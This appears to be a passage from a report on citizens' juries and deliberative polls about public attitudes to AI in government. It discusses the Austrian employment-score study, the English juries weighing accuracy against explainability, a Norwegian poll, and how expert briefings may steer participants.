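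Someone has to record what the jurors say and correct mistakes. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, describe a one-day jury in which the facilitator put the jurors' criteria into words for the written record. They acknowledge that the facilitator's wording affected the result, although the facilitator tried not to add meaning.

Mistakes in small groups are the hardest to catch, because there may be no expert at the table. Suppose a juror in Aldwick says the fraud software stops payments automatically, when it sends the claim to an officer. If nobody corrects this, the group will spend an hour judging a system the council has not proposed. The facilitators could keep a list of disputed facts, have a named person answer each one, and read the answers to the whole jury before the next session.

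### Learning in groups and alone

In *Better Together?*, Schmude and colleagues compared how people used the same explanations of the Austrian employment score in groups and alone. The 43 participants were 12 individuals and eight groups with 31 members in total. They received printed cards, each with a question and a short answer. There were 36 cards, nine in each of four modules:

- **Data** covered what the records contained and their limits.
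- **System details** covered the factors in the formula, their weights and some examples.
- **Usage** covered how counsellors would work with the score and with job-seekers.
- **Context** covered why the agency wanted the system, whom it was for and who was responsible.

Participants read a mock newspaper article, then started with the basic cards and could ask for more detailed ones. They answered four questions about Harald, an invented job-seeker, such as whether he could appeal and whether the system would rate his chances as high, medium or low. Before and after using the cards, everyone voted privately on whether the agency should use the system. Each group also made a joint decision.

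Individuals got about three of the four questions about Harald right on average, while group members got about two. Individuals often calculated Harald's exact score, but none of the groups did. One group was confused because the rough weights on one card, which were meant to make the formula easier to read, did not match the exact weights on another, so its members guessed by comparing Harald with a different job-seeker.

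Education and extra time may explain part of the individuals' advantage. Eleven of the 12 had been to university, compared with about half of the group members, and they had 20 minutes for the questions instead of 15. Working together also didn't always lower scores. The members of one group, who worked in job training and knew one another well, all got full marks.

Groups were better at interpreting what they read than people who took part alone. Members explained cards to one another, left the arithmetic to whoever was good at it, and compared the system with their own experience. In one group, a member argued that a person's schooling was a plain fact that a score could be based on. Another replied that someone with four years of school could still be very educated. Several people who took part alone said they missed this kind of exchange.

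Discussion also gave some individuals a lot of influence. In one group, a supporter of the system read the weights and was shocked that it favoured men and counted care duties only against women. All three of the group's supporters then changed their votes to no. In another group, three of the four members changed their votes to yes. They had looked mostly at the data cards and less at the weights. The only original supporter argued that a flawed system was better than a counsellor who dislikes you, and one of the others voted yes just to reach an agreement.

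Seven of the eight groups rejected the system, but the private votes were less one-sided. Ten of the 31 group members supported it before they saw the cards, and 11 did at the end, after six people changed to yes and five to no. Reporting only the joint decisions would have hidden, for example, that one group of job-seekers rejected the system even though three of its five members voted for it in private afterwards.

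The two groups of job-seekers had the most trouble with the cards. One member compared the language to letters from a court, in which each word was clear but the meaning was not. Another said "I'm too stupid for that" and gave up. The system would have scored people like them, so an explanation they can't follow fails the people with the most at stake. Schmude and colleagues recommend writing explanations with those affected and combining private reading with group discussion. They also suggest asking someone to argue the opposing side, which might have helped the group that agreed too quickly.

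### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, juries in Coventry and Manchester considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the systems less accurate. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and chose groups that roughly matched the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education.

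Witnesses introduced the trade-off and the law, then one argued for putting accuracy first and another for putting explanations first. The jurors then worked through four scenarios. For each, they read a description, watched a video of someone who knew the field, questioned a computer scientist and talked in small groups before voting, according to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped run the juries.

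They had to choose between three imaginary systems, whose accuracy figures appear in the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019). System A followed rules that could be traced from start to finish. System B could show which factors mattered but not how they mattered. System C used deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and gave no explanation. These are the combined votes of the 36 jurors:

| Scenario | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
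|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors did not vote on the systems before hearing the evidence, so nobody can say how many changed their minds. Before the organisers selected them, 23 of the 36 had said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve, about the same share as in a national survey. Those answers don't show how they would have voted, because someone can dislike automation and still prefer the most accurate system.

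In the medical scenarios, jurors cared most about getting the right result quickly. One compared the kidney decision to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." In the other two scenarios, they wanted explanations so that a rejected applicant could improve, an offender could change, and people could find and challenge bias. Some doubted that accuracy meant much in hiring, since there may be no single best person for a job.

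The juries differed widely on recruitment, which the overall result doesn't show. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, while in Manchester six jurors chose each system. Both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators.

### How the three systems shaped the verdicts

The organisers built the trade-off between accuracy and explainability into the scenarios as an assumption. Van der Veer and colleagues write that they chose the accuracy levels to give jurors clear choices, and that the levels did not necessarily match the performance of real systems. The ICO, which helped to commission the juries, knew that some experts consider the trade-off artificial, but it wanted a simple choice that would show how much people valued explanations.

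Out of 1,000 possible strokes, System A would get 250 wrong and System C would get 50 wrong. A juror who thought explanations were very important might still refuse to accept 200 extra mistakes to get them. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors said an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three chose a system that gave one, so at least ten gave up an explanation they wanted. They might have voted differently if getting an explanation had meant losing one percentage point of accuracy instead of 20.

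The single accuracy figure also combined missed strokes with false alarms. In the offender case, "accurate" presumably meant that the system correctly predicted who would reoffend, but police records show only who was caught.

Technical research partly supports the assumption. Complex models can find patterns that simple ones miss, particularly in images, so a trade-off is plausible for a system that reads brain scans. The trade-off is less certain for data that fits in a table, such as age or previous convictions. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on such data. One of her examples was a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula used in American courts. Van der Veer and colleagues agree that simple models can sometimes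 match complex ones in healthcare.

At meetings the ICO held with industry after the juries, some practitioners said that the real obstacle to explaining decisions is cost, and that companies use technical difficulty as an excuse.

Explanations can also reveal that an accuracy figure is misleading. In a well-known case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, a model learned from hospital records that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively. This pattern would have raised the model's accuracy in a test on the same records, but a doctor who could read its rules would see the danger at once. The jurors could not consider whether their accuracy figure was misleading in this way, because the scenarios presented 95% as a fact. The ICO later accepted that the juries had arguably heard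 too much about accuracy and nothing about how robust the systems were.

The choice of witnesses may also have affected jurors' views. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after strokes. In the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or someone with a criminal record, who might have made them value explanations even more. Doctors might have had the same effect in the medical scenarios. In an earlier survey of 170 doctors, 88% preferred AI that came with explanations, although they were not asked to give up any accuracy for them.

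Still, the three systems jurors chose between probably don't fully account for the difference between medicine and the other fields. Jurors also rated how important an explanation was in each scenario, without choosing a system. Ten of the 36 called it very or fairly important for a stroke diagnosis, compared with 24 for recruitment and 26 for criminal justice. They had heard the same evidence by then, so their ratings are weaker support than an independent survey would be.

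The verdicts are best read as judgments about whether an explanation is worth a given loss of accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances may not be what citizens want. That is reasonable where the trade-off exists, but the votes provide little evidence about cases where a system can be both accurate and easy to explain. A future jury could start by comparing two equally accurate systems, then widen the gap in accuracy until jurors change their votes. It should also consider AI that writes its own explanations. Language models now do this fluently, but the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced the decision.

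### A deliberative poll in Norway

In Norway, people became more supportive of AI after deliberating. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on two one-day events in June and September 2022. Participants considered using AI to decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and who gets parole.

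Each small group voted on which two questions to send to a panel of experts, and a moderator asked the most popular ones. Voting stops a confident speaker from taking over the session, but a question that matters only to a few people, such as refugees, may never reach the experts.

The study compared 118 people who deliberated with a control group of 89. The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives their average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

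| Use of AI | Deliberated: before | Deliberated: after | Control: before | Control: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Support rose by 0.8 to 1 point more among people who deliberated than in the control group. Their ratings of their own knowledge, on a five-point scale, also rose by about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than the control group's, both for AI and for how the authorities currently handle refugees and sick leave.

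Arnesen and colleagues present this as experimental evidence that knowledge goes together with support. The experiment shows that the event as a whole raised support, but it is less clear that knowledge was the reason. Nobody tested what participants knew, and reading briefing material, meeting one another or listening to experts could each have changed their minds. A prediction test before and after the event would have shown whether the people who learned most were also the ones whose support rose most.

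The sample was also unusual. The researchers invited about 24,000 randomly selected people, and 207 (less than 1%) took part. Among participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of those invited. People over 70 and non-voters were underrepresented. Adjusting for age, gender and county made almost no difference to the results, but the researchers did not adjust for education. The events also took place before ChatGPT's release, so participants today would arrive with different ideas about AI.

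Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run a larger deliberative poll with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, involving people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Arnesen, Tai and Serban use it in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* to study whether deliberation changes optimism about AI more in some groups than in others. Optimism does not measure how much people learned. Because Meta develops AI, it also matters who wrote the briefing and who approved it.

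### Does teaching the experts' model steer people?

Experts can leave a whole option out of their model, as the comparisons of coal and nuclear power did. If the model for Aldwick's fraud software omits the option of hiring two more officers, jurors could learn the model, pass every prediction test and never consider hiring. Better teaching would pass on the experts' omission more completely. This is a serious objection to using an expert model in a jury, and interviewing residents beforehand will only partly answer it, because they may not think of the missing option either.

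The most direct evidence of steering comes from Kennedy and colleagues' jury of 12 people, which met in 2019 to draw up criteria for trustworthy data-driven systems. Kennedy, one of the organisers, gave a talk on five benefits and five risks. The last risk was that people rely too much on systems that look scientific, and most of the questions that followed were about it. Jurors then added six criteria to their list, four of them directly related to that risk. None of the six made the top five that morning, but "human fail-safes" ranked fifth on the jury's final list.

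Kennedy and colleagues point out that earlier research had not identified human fail-safes as a public priority. If the talk had ended with a different risk, the final list might have been different too, but the experiment had no second jury that heard a different talk. However, human oversight is a sensible priority, and the jurors' original priorities, such as transparency and personal control, stayed near the top.

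Other results suggest that briefings have more influence on what people discuss than on which side they take. The Austrian cards moved people in both directions, and participants in Coventry and Manchester voted differently on recruitment after receiving the same evidence. In Kennedy and colleagues' jury, participants had become more worried about data-driven systems before they heard from any expert. These results don't rule out the possibility that briefings steer opinion. In the Norwegian poll, average support rose for all three uses of AI, but because everyone had the same materials, we can't tell how much of the rise those materials caused.

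Defenders of juries also point to the discussion itself. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites evidence from face-to-face meetings that well-organised, moderated discussion among people with different views makes opinions less polarised. But opinions could also converge because participants all read the same one-sided briefing, so less polarisation does not prove that the process was fair.

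Organisers have three more specific protections, each with a weakness:

| Protection | What it can do | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rival witnesses | Expose claims that experts dispute | The English juries heard a case for accuracy and a case for explanations, but the scenarios still made jurors choose between the two. |
| Participants' own questions | Bring in subjects the organisers missed | A Brussels juror noticed the missing question about whether to use AI, but the organisers had already ruled it out. |
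| Published materials | Let outsiders find errors and omissions | Anyone can now examine the English juries' scenarios, but only after the jurors have voted. |

Rival witnesses are most useful when they disagree about facts and framing as well as priorities. For Aldwick, one witness could defend the fraud software and another could argue for spending the money on staff. Questioning works better if jurors can also ask for a new witness and if organisers publish the questions they could not answer. Publishing the briefing a few weeks before the jury meets would give opponents time to object while the council can still change it.

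These three protections might plausibly prevent steering, but there is little evidence that they do. The English juries had all three and still relied on a doubtful assumption. Neither the juries nor the Norwegian poll compared participants with and without a protection, so their results can't show whether the protections reduced steering.

Aldwick could run such a comparison before its jury meets. A supporter and an opponent of the software would each write a two-page briefing, and someone independent would check both for errors. The council would send each briefing to a different group of 200 randomly chosen residents, then ask everyone the same factual questions and how they would vote. If both groups answered the factual questions equally well but voted very differently, the choice of facts would be influencing people's votes even though every statement was true. In that case, the jury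 should receive both briefings, with a note of what each one leaves out.
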